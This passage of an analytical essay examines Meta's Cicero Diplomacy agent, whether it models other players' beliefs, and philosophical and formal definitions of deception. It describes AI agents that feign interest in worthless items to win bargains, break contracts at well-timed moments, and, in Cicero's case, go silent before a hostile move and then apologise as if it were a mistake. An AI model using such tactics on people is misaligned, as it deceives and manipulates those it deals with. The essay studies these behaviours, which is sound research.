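Private messages create a problem for the planner that doesn't arise in no-press Diplomacy. Suppose Cicero is playing Italy and has privately discussed a move to Venice with Austria. If piKL used all of Cicero's conversations to predict all seven players at once, the simulated France would adjust to a plan that the real France doesn't know about.

Cicero avoids this by making a separate prediction for each of the six other players. To predict France, it runs piKL on Italy and France alone, with anchor policies that depend on the board, the recent orders and the conversation between those two. The other five players, including Austria, follow a policy that does not depend on messages.

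Predicting each player's orders separately misses the deals players make with each other. For example, Germany may have privately agreed to support a French move, and Cicero can't tell whether the move is to the Ruhr or Munich. If Cicero sampled each country's orders independently, with both options equally likely, Germany would support a move that France doesn't make in half of the samples. Cicero therefore draws 1,000 combinations of orders from its six predictions and uses a policy trained by self-play to give more weight to combinations that fit together. The policy takes no messages as input, but its training started from human games, where allies' orders tend to match because the allies have talked.

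### How Cicero picks its own move

Cicero predicts other players with probabilities, but it chooses its own orders by taking the single move with the highest total of

expected score + 0.003 × ln(anchor probability of the move)

The anchor probability here is the chance that a person would make the move after the same conversation. A promise affects the rule only through that probability. If people who have written such messages usually keep their word, the promised move gets a bonus.

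The bonus is small. With the earlier anchor probabilities of 0.7 for keeping a promise and 0.3 for attacking, the difference in bonus between the two moves is 0.003 × ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.0025. Cicero therefore attacks if doing so raises its expected share of the score by more than a quarter of a percentage point, when an average player's share is 14.3%. Brown and colleagues describe the effect as a preference for consistency with the dialogue when several moves have similar values. Most of the λ values for the other players are larger than 0.003, so the dialogue affects Cicero's forecasts of their moves more than it affects Cicero's choice of its own.

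The expected scores come from a value function, a network that estimates each player's final score from the position. Cicero's designers trained it by self-play, with a penalty for straying from human-like moves. They left messages out because simulating whole conversations in every practice game would have taken too much computation. The network's estimate is based on the board and the recent orders, and it is the same whether or not the other players trust Cicero.

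### The league games

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. Nobody had told them that one player in these games was a program. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and a game ended after the game year 1908 if nobody had won. Each player's score was then proportional to the square of their supply center count, which favors a big lead.

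Cicero's mean score was 25.8%, and its opponents' was 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The comparison with 12.4% slightly overstates Cicero's advantage, because the seven players' scores add up to 100% and every point Cicero gains lowers its opponents' average. An equal share would be 14.3%, and Cicero scored about 1.8 times that.

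Cicero also passed for human. It sent 5,277 messages, and the only recorded suspicion was a remark in the chat after a game that one of its accounts might be a bot. Time pressure probably helped, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge, since people with five minutes to negotiate with six others also make odd mistakes. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports that Cicero still won nearly all its games against players who knew they faced a bot.

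A score like this shows that Cicero's predictions were good enough to beat most of the people in the league, but not whether any of the predictions were about beliefs.

### Intentions

The part of the abstract's claim that concerns intentions is well supported. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which Cicero, playing France, is fighting England and proposes a truce, and they compare what it does after different replies. When England agrees to withdraw if France does, Cicero assigns an 85% probability to an English retreat and pulls its own fleet back. When England answers that it can't trust France, Cicero assigns about a 90% probability to an English attack, keeps its armies on the coast and attacks Edinburgh. England has the same units and wants supply centers just as much in both versions, so Cicero's forecast changes in response to the difference in England's plan.

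In another version, England offers to leave if France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies in place, because vacating both territories would leave it too exposed. It can therefore respond to a proposal without trusting all of it.

In its refusal, England states its belief that France would betray it. Cicero turns this message into a probability that England will attack. It would give much the same probability for an England that trusted France and only wanted the territory, as long as people who write either kind of message tend to attack. The example doesn't show whether anything inside Cicero distinguishes the two cases.

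### The case that Cicero models beliefs

The best evidence that Cicero models other players' beliefs is how it handles secrets. When it predicts what France will do, it sets aside what only Italy and Austria know, much as a child answering the question about Sally has to set aside what happened while she was out of the room. A system that didn't do this would keep expecting its targets to prepare for attacks they knew nothing about.

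The pairwise calculation also contains something that works like an expectation about Cicero itself. In the earlier case, France has promised England peace, and England should defend its border if the chance of an attack is above 1/3. If Cicero is playing France, piKL needs a policy for France as well to predict England's move, and it builds that policy from their conversation. Defending looks better to England if the policy attacks with probability 0.54, as in the example with λ = 1, but an open border looks very slightly better if the probability is 0.32, as with λ = 10.

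In this calculation, the probability of a French attack serves as England's credence. It can differ from the truth, because the prediction for England doesn't use the orders Cicero has settled on. In its publicity, Meta AI (2022) says that Cicero "also predicts what other players think the agent's policy will be", and Meta AI's *AI at Meta presents Cicero* repeats the claim in similar words. The claim has a real basis in the algorithm, and it would make Cicero's forecast of England depend on a rudimentary second-order belief.

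But the resemblance is limited, because England's supposed expectation comes from the equilibrium calculation, in which each simulated player responds to the policy the other is actually following. Cicero makes the same forecast for a gullible England as for a suspicious one unless their messages differ in a way that the anchor policy picks up. England also can't be wrong about Germany in this calculation, because Cicero represents Germany throughout with a single policy that ignores messages.

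In one version of the earlier counterfactual probe, Germany tells France that its warning went to England, and in the other that it went to Italy. Cicero's forecast for England is the same in both cases by design, because it uses only the conversation between England and France. This rule keeps secrets out of the forecast, but it also excludes news about what the other player has learned. Cicero's record of its messages with England matches what England knows only as long as nobody else tells England anything important.

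The value filter provides weaker support. It computes how a message changes the recipient's anchor policy and then the recipient's probable orders, without working out what the recipient now takes to be true. When Brown and colleagues write that under its design "messages affect outcomes only through beliefs", "beliefs" therefore amounts to a predicted policy.

### The case against

The word is also confusing in the caption to the main paper's diagram of Cicero's architecture, which says that planning produces "beliefs about other players' actions". These are Cicero's own predictions of what the others will do, and any program that forecasts moves has beliefs in that sense. The introduction does discuss other players' beliefs, but as something that a good negotiator needs to understand. The description of the method has no variable for what England believes about the world. By contrast, the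 agent in *ℵ-IPOMDP* has a separate quantity for what it thinks another player believes about it, and uses this to compute what that player will do.

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis drew the same conclusion from the architecture within days of Cicero's release. Writing in *Communications of the ACM* (2022), they gave examples of what a human player presumably thinks, such as "France thinks that Belgium is moving to Holland", and observed that Cicero succeeds without directly representing such thoughts. However, Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra (2024), in *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence*, note that others have called the approach an elementary theory of mind, and quote a Cicero researcher who said that the substance of the work was understanding players' "beliefs, goals and intentions". Neither remark identifies a part of the system that models players' beliefs.

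Marcus and Davis are right about the parts that Meta's team designed, though perhaps not about everything the networks learned. The anchor policy comes from a network trained on the games of people who reasoned about each other's beliefs, and the network may have learned something like distrust from their messages. The published tests measured Cicero's scores, message quality and filter accuracy, and none of them would reveal such a representation. Finding one would take an experiment on the network's internal components, like the one Sahin and colleagues ran with false-belief stories.

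Cicero's treatment of lies is clearer evidence against the claim. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false, so recognizing one requires some view of what the speaker believes. Bakhtin and colleagues say that Cicero "does not explicitly predict whether a message is deceptive". If England promises to retreat but would gain a lot by attacking, piKL raises the probability of an attack. The increase is the same whether England is lying or means its promise but will be tempted to break it later. The difference may not matter for choosing this turn's orders, but it matters a good deal for deciding whether to deal with England again.

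The design is weakest on later turns. Bakhtin and colleagues state that Cicero "reasoned about dialogue purely in terms of players' actions for the current turn", and that it did not model how its messages might affect its relationships over a whole game. Cicero can react to damage already done, since next turn's anchor policy will take account of England's angry messages, but it can't predict that damage. Its value function doesn't take messages as input, so it rates a position just as highly after a betrayal as after an honest win if the board and the recent orders are the same. Adam Lerer, another member of the team quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, said that Cicero "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying", and gave this as one reason the team abandoned deception.

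The intents have the same narrow range. They can specify which moves the language model talks about, but they can't make it ask a question, explain a decision or reveal information at a useful moment. Negotiators do these things to find out or change what someone believes. The team considered richer intents, including ones that covered a third player's moves or set the tone of a message. It decided against them because they were harder to label in human games, harder for the planner to choose, and more likely to push the language model into situations unlike its training data.

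## How much of Cicero's success comes from talk

Cicero could have earned its league score mainly by giving good orders, while its messages did little more than keep people from noticing it was a bot. If so, its wins are weak evidence that it understands its partners. Its planner does model people to some extent, because it predicts their moves partly from human habits, but it could do that without understanding how to change someone's mind.

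*More Victories, Less Cooperation* tries to separate the effects of Cicero's strategy and its communication. It describes games among copies of Cicero and games between Cicero and people, and concludes that Cicero wins through strategy rather than communication.

### Copies of Cicero with and without messages

In the first experiment, seven copies of Cicero played each other 180 times. In each game, the researchers picked three powers at random that could send messages, while the other four played as if the game were no-press. They varied what the three could send, with 60 games for each version:

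- ordinary English, as in the league
- only messages about game actions, which a program identified by translating each message into abstract meaning representation (AMR), a notation for who does what to whom
- random messages from old human games, matched to the sender, recipient and year

Each game stopped after 14 movement turns. The researchers then estimated how many supply centers a player gained from each kind of message and from each of the seven powers.

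Messages about game actions did best, but they added only 0.2 supply centers compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing France rather than Russia, the median power, added 2.8 centers (2.0 to 3.6).

That ratio is less certain than it looks. If the true gain from talk were 0.9 centers, at the top of the interval, the ratio would be about three. A gain of 0.9 would also matter, since an equal share of the 34 centers is just under five. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit from this kind of talk, but not a moderate one.

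The 0.2 figure also comes from comparing meaningful messages with random ones, so it doesn't measure how the three talkers would have done if they had sent no messages. Cicero uses whatever it receives to predict the sender's moves, so a random message could have misled the recipient, which might have helped or hurt the sender.

Games among copies of the same agent probably understate the effect of talk in games with people. With four powers silent, each talker had only two others who could answer, and they might be on the far side of the map. Copies also share the same networks, so each can predict the others fairly well without messages. People's plans are harder to predict, so their messages can reveal more.

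Other Diplomacy agents have benefited from communicating with each other. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, gave agents a way to agree on contracts about joint plans, and these agents outperformed agents that couldn't. A contract is more direct than a chat message, so the small effect of messages among copies of Cicero may be due more to how Cicero uses them than to the game.

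### Games against people

The second experiment consisted of 24 games, each with two to four human players from Diplomacy forums and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Players had ten minutes to negotiate each turn, twice as long as in the league. Unlike the league players, they knew from the start that they faced bots, but not which powers the bots were playing.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. This is less lopsided than it sounds, because copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats. If all the players had been equally good and every game had a winner, Cicero would have won about 14. The average number of supply centers at the end of the game gives a better comparison:

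| Power | Human players | Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 |

Cicero did better with every power, though the gap was small for Italy and very large for Austria and Turkey. Some of these averages come from few games. For example, only five people played England.

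To find out whether talk explained the difference, the researchers asked the human players to enter their intended moves before each round of negotiation. For Cicero, they used the intents its planner supplied to its language model. They then used the AMR program to extract the moves mentioned in each message and compared them with the final orders.

A message counts as persuasion if it suggests a move that the recipient had not planned but then makes. For example, England persuades Germany if Germany plans to move to the North Sea, England suggests Sweden instead, and Germany's final orders include the move to Sweden. If Germany agrees to go to Sweden but attacks England in Norway, it has broken a commitment. The same is true if Germany sends the unit to Denmark to hold off France and forgets to tell England, because the reason doesn't affect the measure.

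| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages flagged as broken commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% (35 of 2,276) |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% (63 of 5,151) |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% (53 of 6,960) |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% (77 of 13,319) |

People and Cicero both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but when the recipient was human, people succeeded about twice as often as Cicero. When the recipient was Cicero, the human advantage nearly disappeared (8.6% versus 7.0%), so the difference seems to depend partly on the recipient.

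One likely reason is that the players could often tell which powers were bots. Their guesses had an average F-score of 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end. The F-score combines the share of accused players who were bots with the share of bots that were found, and equals 1 for perfect guesses. A player who has spotted a bot may ignore its suggestions, however good they are. Cicero may therefore have been more persuasive in the league than 10.9% suggests.

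The definition of persuasion probably lowers Cicero's measured success at persuading players too. Its planner proposes moves that the recipient is fairly likely to make anyway, and a proposal that matches the recipient's existing plan can't count as a success. A message that persuades someone to keep a plan they would otherwise have changed can't count either.

### How far to trust the broken-commitment rates

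The figures for broken commitments are much rougher than those for persuasion. When the program flagged a message as persuasion, it was right 81% of the time (precision), and it found 72% of the real cases (recall). For broken commitments, precision was 51% and recall was 71%. These figures are based on only 28 messages that experts had labelled as lies, in a sample of 4,792. The program found 20 of them and wrongly flagged 19 other messages.

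In one false alarm, Italy promised to retreat to Budapest if Turkey dislodged its unit from Serbia, and the program misinterpreted this as a promise to move to Serbia. The program also misses lies that don't mention a move. In one game, a human playing Italy welcomed an alliance proposed by Cicero, which was playing Turkey, but didn't intend to keep to it. The program had no move to check against Italy's orders.

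The program raised 19 false alarms on 4,764 honest messages, a rate of 0.4%, which is more than half of the 0.76% recorded for Cicero's messages to people. If false alarms were equally common for every sender, removing them would make Cicero look even more reliable compared with people. But the program sometimes invents a move when a player only writes "Sure", so it would overcount broken commitments for anyone who often replies that way. The data are consistent with Cicero breaking fewer stated commitments than people did, but they don't establish how many fewer.

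*Should I Trust You* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later added an estimate of how much a proposed deal was worth to the players. Its detector found human deception with higher precision than a language model, which flagged many honest messages as deceptive.

### Suspicion of Cicero

The human players marked each message they received as true or as a lie. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of messages from other people, even though Cicero broke its commitments less often than people did. Their suspicions were a poor guide to actual lies. Of the 45 deliberate lies that people admitted telling other people, the recipients caught five.

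Human players admitted to 273 lies to Cicero, many more than they admitted telling each other. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* reports that lies to Cicero made up 3.7% of all the messages people sent, and lies to other people 0.6%. This exaggerates the contrast, because people wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other. About 5% of the messages to Cicero were lies, compared with 2% of the messages to people. The researchers suggest that players lied to Cicero because they thought it wouldn't hold a grudge.

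These results support the tactical explanation better than the games among copies do. Cicero's human opponents distrusted it, lied to it and mostly ignored its suggestions, yet it finished with more supply centers.

### Play without any messages

Results from no-press agents also suggest how far planning can go by itself. Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of Meta's no-press agent, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one bot and six humans, all anonymous. Among the 48 participants who played more than two games, the two versions had the highest average scores. They came first and third by Elo rating, which accounts for opponents' strength.

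Diplodocus and Cicero predict other players with the same planning algorithm, so the algorithm can evidently beat strong human players without a language model. But Diplodocus's opponents couldn't talk either, and a silent agent might do much worse against six people who were arranging support with one another.

Players can also communicate through their moves. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, recalls playing Austria against Diplodocus as Italy (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Finds A Way*). Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centers, which players normally treat as an act of war. It then built fleets and repeatedly supported Austrian units that didn't need support. Zijlstra took this as an offer of friendship and left Austria a little exposed, and Diplodocus launched "a crippling attack". Its moves gave Zijlstra a false belief, but it may not have chosen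 them for that purpose. Training could have taught it that such positions tend to turn out well without teaching it why.

*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a language model can play strongly without messages too. The researchers trained a model to choose orders for one unit at a time, using move values that piKL had calculated. It won 22.3% of its games against a mix of other programs, while Cicero, playing without messages, won 20.5%. All the programs in this comparison chose their moves without searching ahead, which removed part of Cicero's usual strength. Against six copies of Cicero with search, DipLLM still won more than the 14.3% of games that would be an equal share.

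The special training accounts for most of this. Against six copies of an older agent that imitates human play, the model won 25.2% of games after training, compared with 6.7% before. Xu and colleagues also describe a game in which DipLLM, as England, kept French units busy with two armies while its fleets attacked the poorly defended Mid-Atlantic. They call this deception, but an agent can find such an attack by predicting where the French units will go, without considering what France believes. No people played in these games, so the results don't show how well DipLLM would anticipate human opponents.

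### What talk may still contribute

Marcus and Davis also pointed out that short turns favor computers by leaving less room for negotiation, and that people might still dominate longer games. An early commenter on an online forum wondered whether a good no-press agent with mediocre chat would have done as well as Cicero in the league.

Another forum commentator, an experienced Diplomacy player, argued nearly the opposite after studying a sample game. This player thought Cicero was mediocre at tactics and poor at strategy, but gained a lot by writing detailed replies to all six opponents every turn. People rarely have time for this, and they tend to go quiet with someone they are about to attack, which warns the victim. The low opinion of Cicero's tactics is hard to reconcile with how well Diplodocus did, but later data support the point about message volume. In the 24 games with people, Cicero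 sent about 205 messages per seat and people sent about 107. Turns of five or ten minutes therefore help Cicero's talk as well as its tactics. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* suggests that 15-minute turns might improve communication, since the number of messages may overwhelm inexperienced players.

Meta's team maintained that the dialogue mattered, provided the planner controlled it. In an online question-and-answer session, *We're the Meta AI research team behind CICERO*, a team member posting as MetaAI_Official called this control "critical to this research". The evidence comes from Bakhtin and colleagues, who report that experts rated messages as better when the model was given an intent. Those ratings don't show that better messages won more games.

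The team also published an exchange in which Cicero changed another player's mind. Playing France, Cicero asked for Tunis, and Turkey refused to give it up. Cicero replied that Turkey could take Serbia and Rome instead. When Turkey called these impossible targets, Cicero listed the fleet moves that would lead to Rome, and Turkey agreed. This is persuasion, but a member of the research team was playing Turkey in a test game, and the team chose the example.

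Zijlstra describes another benefit of talk, which neither the persuasion measure nor the broken-commitment measure would record. Cicero sometimes stopped writing to a partner before making a move the partner would dislike, then often apologized on the next turn for not having seen the partner's message in time. According to Zijlstra, people often accepted this as an honest mistake and kept working with Cicero, at least the first time. The excuse worked because it changed what the partner believed about why Cicero made the move. Zijlstra gives no count of these cases, but even a few saved alliances could affect a league score.

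Among human players, those who negotiate more also tend to do better. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label eight negotiation tactics in human games. All eight were associated with gaining supply centers over the game year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24, followed by building rapport at 0.20. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in gains. Causation may also run the other way, since a player about to take a center has more to arrange and may attract more potential allies.

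A direct test would have Cicero play with and without its messages against people who believed that all the players were human. Meta's team never ran one. The reason it gave in the same question-and-answer session was that people would find a silent agent frustrating, refuse to cooperate with it and soon recognize it as an AI. If so, talk contributed to Cicero's league score, but perhaps only because people don't ally with players who never write back. Cicero could avoid that problem by sending friendly, relevant messages, without understanding anyone's beliefs.

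*More Victories, Less Cooperation* proposed a partial version of the test, in which Cicero could send people only messages about game actions. The proposed 5 to 10 games would be enough to reveal a collapse in Cicero's win rate but not a moderate fall.

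## Lies, broken promises and deception, and which of them need a model of belief

If Cicero can keep partners friendly without understanding their beliefs, it might also be able to mislead them without that understanding. Whether this counts as deception depends on the definition. Diplomacy players tend to use "lied", "betrayed" and "deceived" for the same move, but these are different acts, and some require much less knowledge of the victim than others.

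### Five acts that are easy to confuse

Suppose France has a fleet in Brest, from which it can attack England through the Channel.

| Act | Example | What makes it this act |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | France has decided to attack and tells England that the fleet will stay in Brest | France states something it takes to be false, so that England will believe it |
| Breaking a commitment | France promises to stay in Brest and means it, then gets a better offer from Germany and attacks | France doesn't play the move it stated |
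| Withholding a plan | France has decided to attack and writes to England only about Belgium | France leaves its plan out |
| Feinting | France marches an army toward Munich so that England will expect a war with Germany | France uses a move, not a statement, to suggest a false plan |
| Deceiving | England comes to believe, because of something France did, that the fleet will stay | England ends up with a false belief |

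Under the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), France can lie to England even if England doesn't believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false either, as long as the speaker thinks it is. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his captors that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the comrade is elsewhere, but the comrade turns out to be there. Similarly, if France says it will stay in Brest while planning to leave, then changes its mind and stays, a count of broken commitments would miss the lie.

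A player deceives another only if the other comes to believe something false, but the deceiver doesn't have to say anything false. If France refused Germany's proposal for an attack an hour ago but has since accepted it, France could tell England about the proposal and the refusal and leave out the acceptance. Philosophers call this paltering.

The rules of Diplomacy allow players to break any promise, but players still rely on each other's word, usually with reason. Wongkamjan and colleagues use records of twelve games in which people marked their own messages as true or false, and only 842 of the 17,289 messages, about 5%, were lies. This reliance is a reason to call false messages lies, though some philosophers would say that hardly anyone lies in a game like this. Thomas Carson considers two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate the highest price they can pay, each knowing that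 the other does the same. In his view they aren't lying, because neither is vouching for the truth of what they say.

### What counts as deception

Traditionally, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. In 1977, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan proposed a much broader definition, under which a person can deceive someone by giving them a false belief, keeping them in one, making them lose a true belief or preventing them from gaining one. The deceiver can either cause or merely allow each of these, which makes eight ways to deceive. Under this definition, France's silence about its attack is deception if it leaves England with a false belief that France could have corrected.

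Chisholm and Feehan make intention essential to lying, but not to deceiving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Steffi, who tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. If deception doesn't require intention, Steffi has deceived Paul. Many philosophers reject this and say that she only misled him.

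*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) also drops the requirement of intention, but its definition excludes Steffi's slip. A system deceives if it regularly leads others into false beliefs, and does so because this serves some outcome other than telling the truth. The system doesn't need beliefs or goals of its own. One of the paper's examples is a feint by AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players see only part of the map. AlphaStar learned to send forces to one area as a distraction when it was going to attack somewhere else.

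The most formal definition comes from *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Francis Rhys Ward and three colleagues. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it and apply it to small games. They describe a game as a causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on others. One player deceives another about a claim if three conditions hold:

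- The deceiver intentionally causes the target's decision.
- The target believes the claim, and the claim is false.
- The deceiver does not believe the claim.

Here, "believe" and "intentionally" are defined in terms of behavior. A player believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim is false. A player intends an outcome if it would be willing to act differently if that outcome were guaranteed whatever it did.

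In one of their games, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this and then decides whether to attack. The target gains from attacking only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 point for the action that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. At equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat.

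A weak signaller gets 2 points by defending. If it retreated, the target would attack and the signaller would get only 1. If the target were certain not to attack, the signaller would retreat and get 3, so it defends in order to prevent the attack. The target treats the weak signaller exactly as it would treat a strong one, but would have attacked if it had observed the weakness. All the conditions hold, so the signaller has deceived the target.

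To do this, the signaller only had to know that the target attacks after a retreat. The definition requires the deceiver to intend to influence the target's decision, but it only requires the target's belief to be false. The condition that the deceiver does not believe the claim is also easy to meet. The weak signaller meets it because it would defend regardless of its type, and an agent that had never represented the claim would meet it too.

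### The argument that an agent without a belief model cannot deceive

These definitions give different answers to a simple argument about agents like Cicero:

1. To deceive someone is to try to cause a belief that one takes to be false.
2. Trying to cause a belief requires representing the other player's belief.
3. The agent represents only moves and their values.
4. So the agent does not deceive.

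The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is open to dispute.

*A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) points out that animals and plants deceive, though most of them can't form intentions. On this account, behavior is deceptive if its function is to mislead. Artiga and Paternotte (2018) defend a similar view in *Deception*. A defender of the argument can reply that it concerns only intended deception. That reply is fair, but it excludes a lot that matters, since a partner loses the same supply centers whether or not the deception was intended.

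The functional account of deception is hard to apply to a trained agent. Diplodocus, Meta's no-press agent, supported Austrian units that didn't need support and then attacked Austria. This habit's function is to mislead if training preserved it because it misled opponents, but not if training preserved it because the resulting positions were strong. Finding out which would require examining the training.

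**Does trying to cause a belief require representing it?** An agent could learn to promise peace before each attack only because its attacks then go better. The weak signaller is a similar case. One reply is that such an agent isn't trying to deceive, because it is trying to get another player to make a certain move, not to believe something.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) makes this reply more precise by showing that an agent intends the steps its plan depends on as well as the final goal. For example, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if it were guaranteed to have them. France's promise works by gaining England's trust, so France might intend the trust as well as the undefended border.

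Whether an agent needs a model of belief to deceive intentionally depends on whose causal model we use. Ward and colleagues' subjective definition uses the agent's own. In one of their examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intentionally kill his uncle, because in his model the pedestrian was someone else. By the same reasoning, a Diplomacy agent whose model doesn't include England's trust can't intend to gain it.

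Their behavioral definition uses a model of the actual world instead. Observers fix an outcome and check whether the agent acts differently. As in a counterfactual probe, they can do this without knowing the agent's goals or looking inside it.

In a test of France, Germany might say that it has already convinced England that the French fleet will stay in Brest. If France planned to promise peace to gain England's trust, it no longer needs to, and a promise might even make England suspicious. An agent that has only learned that attacks go better after promises will probably send the promise anyway.

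Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that responds optimally to every possible change and switches policies only when it gains by doing so. This suggests a compromise on the second premise. An agent could mislead England in a few familiar situations without a model of England's beliefs, but an agent that adjusted its lies correctly to every change in what England had heard would have something equivalent to one.

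The behavioral test can give the wrong result for language models, which are far from optimal in this sense. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user. It more likely refused because the extra sentence made the request look dangerous.

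As with Cicero, the agent's trained network may have learned to represent more than the moves and values its designers built in. Park and colleagues also appeal to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays in a system. On that view, an agent could have beliefs about England's beliefs even though its code has no variable for them.

But someone still has to show that an internal state of the agent plays this role. A learned habit may explain the agent's behavior as well as a desire for England to believe something. Telling these explanations apart requires a case where they predict different behavior, such as when Germany has already convinced England of what France wants it to believe. Whether a state plays this role remains uncertain for a system as large as Cicero, but it is easier to assess for two simpler kinds of agent.

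### Bargainers that feigned interest in worthless items

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained neural networks to divide books, hats and balls with a partner by exchanging messages in English. Each side had private values for the items, which added up to 10 points, and both scored zero if they didn't agree.

The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations. The imitators were too willing to compromise, so the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the network practiced against a fixed copy of the imitator, and also had the network plan ahead. To plan, it drafted ten possible messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each and sent the message with the highest average score.

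Lewis and colleagues found "numerous cases" in which their agents pretended to want a worthless item and later conceded it as if compromising, though they don't give a count. In the example they print, only the two hats are worth anything to the agent, at 5 points each. The agent first offers the human the ball and asks for everything else, including four books that are worth nothing to it. The human refuses. The agent then says it needs the hats and the human can have the rest, and the human accepts. The agent gets 10 points and the human gets 6.

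Had the human known that the books were worthless to the agent, they might have done better, for instance by holding out for one of the hats as well, which would have given the human 8 points and the agent 5. So a false belief about the books could have lost the human points, although nobody recorded what the human believed. The agent's opening demand is also one that any aggressive bargainer might make before learning the other side's priorities.

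Lewis and colleagues write that deceit "requires hypothesising the other agent's beliefs" and conclude that their agents learned to deceive. If deceit does require this, their conclusion needs evidence that the agents hypothesized about beliefs, and the design doesn't provide any. The network receives the items' values to its own side and the conversation so far. It predicts both speakers' next words and, at the end, who gets which items. The planner then selects whichever message tends to lead to a high score. Lewis and colleagues note that a model trained only to imitate people is unlikely to produce deceptive messages, because the people in the data were mostly honest, but that such messages may earn a high reward.

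The agents' mistakes also point to learned habits. They often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counteroffer, which frustrated the people they were bargaining with. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the network had learned that negotiations usually end soon after someone writes "I agree", and so predicted that these words would get its offer accepted. Cicero's anchor policy made a similar mistake when Russia thanked England for a convoy that England hadn't agreed to. A negotiator who understood why people stop bargaining after an agreement wouldn't expect "I agree" to get a new demand accepted.

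The agents also repeated the same demand in different words, which worked better on the imitator, their simulated partner, than on people. The version with both reinforcement learning and planning reached a deal 94% of the time with the imitator but only 57% with people. The imitator itself reached a deal with people 77% of the time.

We have no good evidence that these agents deceived anyone under the traditional definition. Under Park and colleagues' definition they probably did, if the tactic was as regular as "numerous cases" suggests and if it fooled people. The same is true under Ward's definition if the agent chose its message to get the human to accept, which is roughly what the planner does. Showing the human the agent's values, and telling the agent that the human has seen them, would be a better test of belief modeling. An agent that feigned interest to create a false belief would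 then stop, but these agents would probably continue because the partner's knowledge never varied in their training data.

### Diplomacy agents that break agreements

The agents built by Kramár and colleagues are simpler still, because they don't use words. Each has a policy and, like Cicero, a value function, which here estimates every player's chance of winning. Before a turn, two agents can agree on a contract that limits what each may do. One type forbids them to attack each other, and another specifies every order each will give.

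Honest agents play only moves that their contracts allow. The simplest agents that deviate act as though they had never made the agreement. More sophisticated ones consider several moves, including some that break the contract, simulate the next turn assuming their partner will keep the contract, and choose the move with the highest value. These agents won two to three times as often as honest ones.

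The agent assumes that its partner will keep its word because the programmers wrote this into the procedure as a restriction on the partner's moves. It would assume the same of a partner who expected betrayal, so the assumption doesn't reflect a belief about the partner's trust. The agent doesn't need to lie either, because it looks for a profitable breach only after making the deal. The honest partner keeps the contract automatically, without judging whether the other side is trustworthy. So these agents break commitments very profitably, but it is doubtful that they deceive anyone in the game.

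Kramár and colleagues then gave the honest agents two ways to respond to a breach. Some stopped making deals with the offender for the rest of the game. Others punished the offender by choosing moves that maximized

own chance of winning − α × offender's chance of winning

with α set to 1, so that hurting the offender counted as much as helping themselves. When most of the players punished breaches, agents that broke contracts whenever it paid won less often than agents that kept them.

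The researchers also tuned an agent to choose the best time to break an agreement when playing against six punishers. It waited until the immediate gain was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. With one type of contract, it first broke an agreement on turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns. It kept 99.8% of its agreements and won only 1.7% more often than the punishers.

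People also tend to keep their promises until a decisive betrayal late in the game, and an observer might infer that such a player had been building up trust. This agent needed only two thresholds, one for the gain from betrayal and one for the other players' strength, and neither involves anyone's beliefs. The punishers don't model beliefs either, because they only compare a player's contract with the move it made. Punishment is an imperfect defense because it leaves the punisher somewhat worse off, and Kramár and colleagues found that agents free to learn might gradually stop punishing.

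### Detecting deceptive proposals from their value

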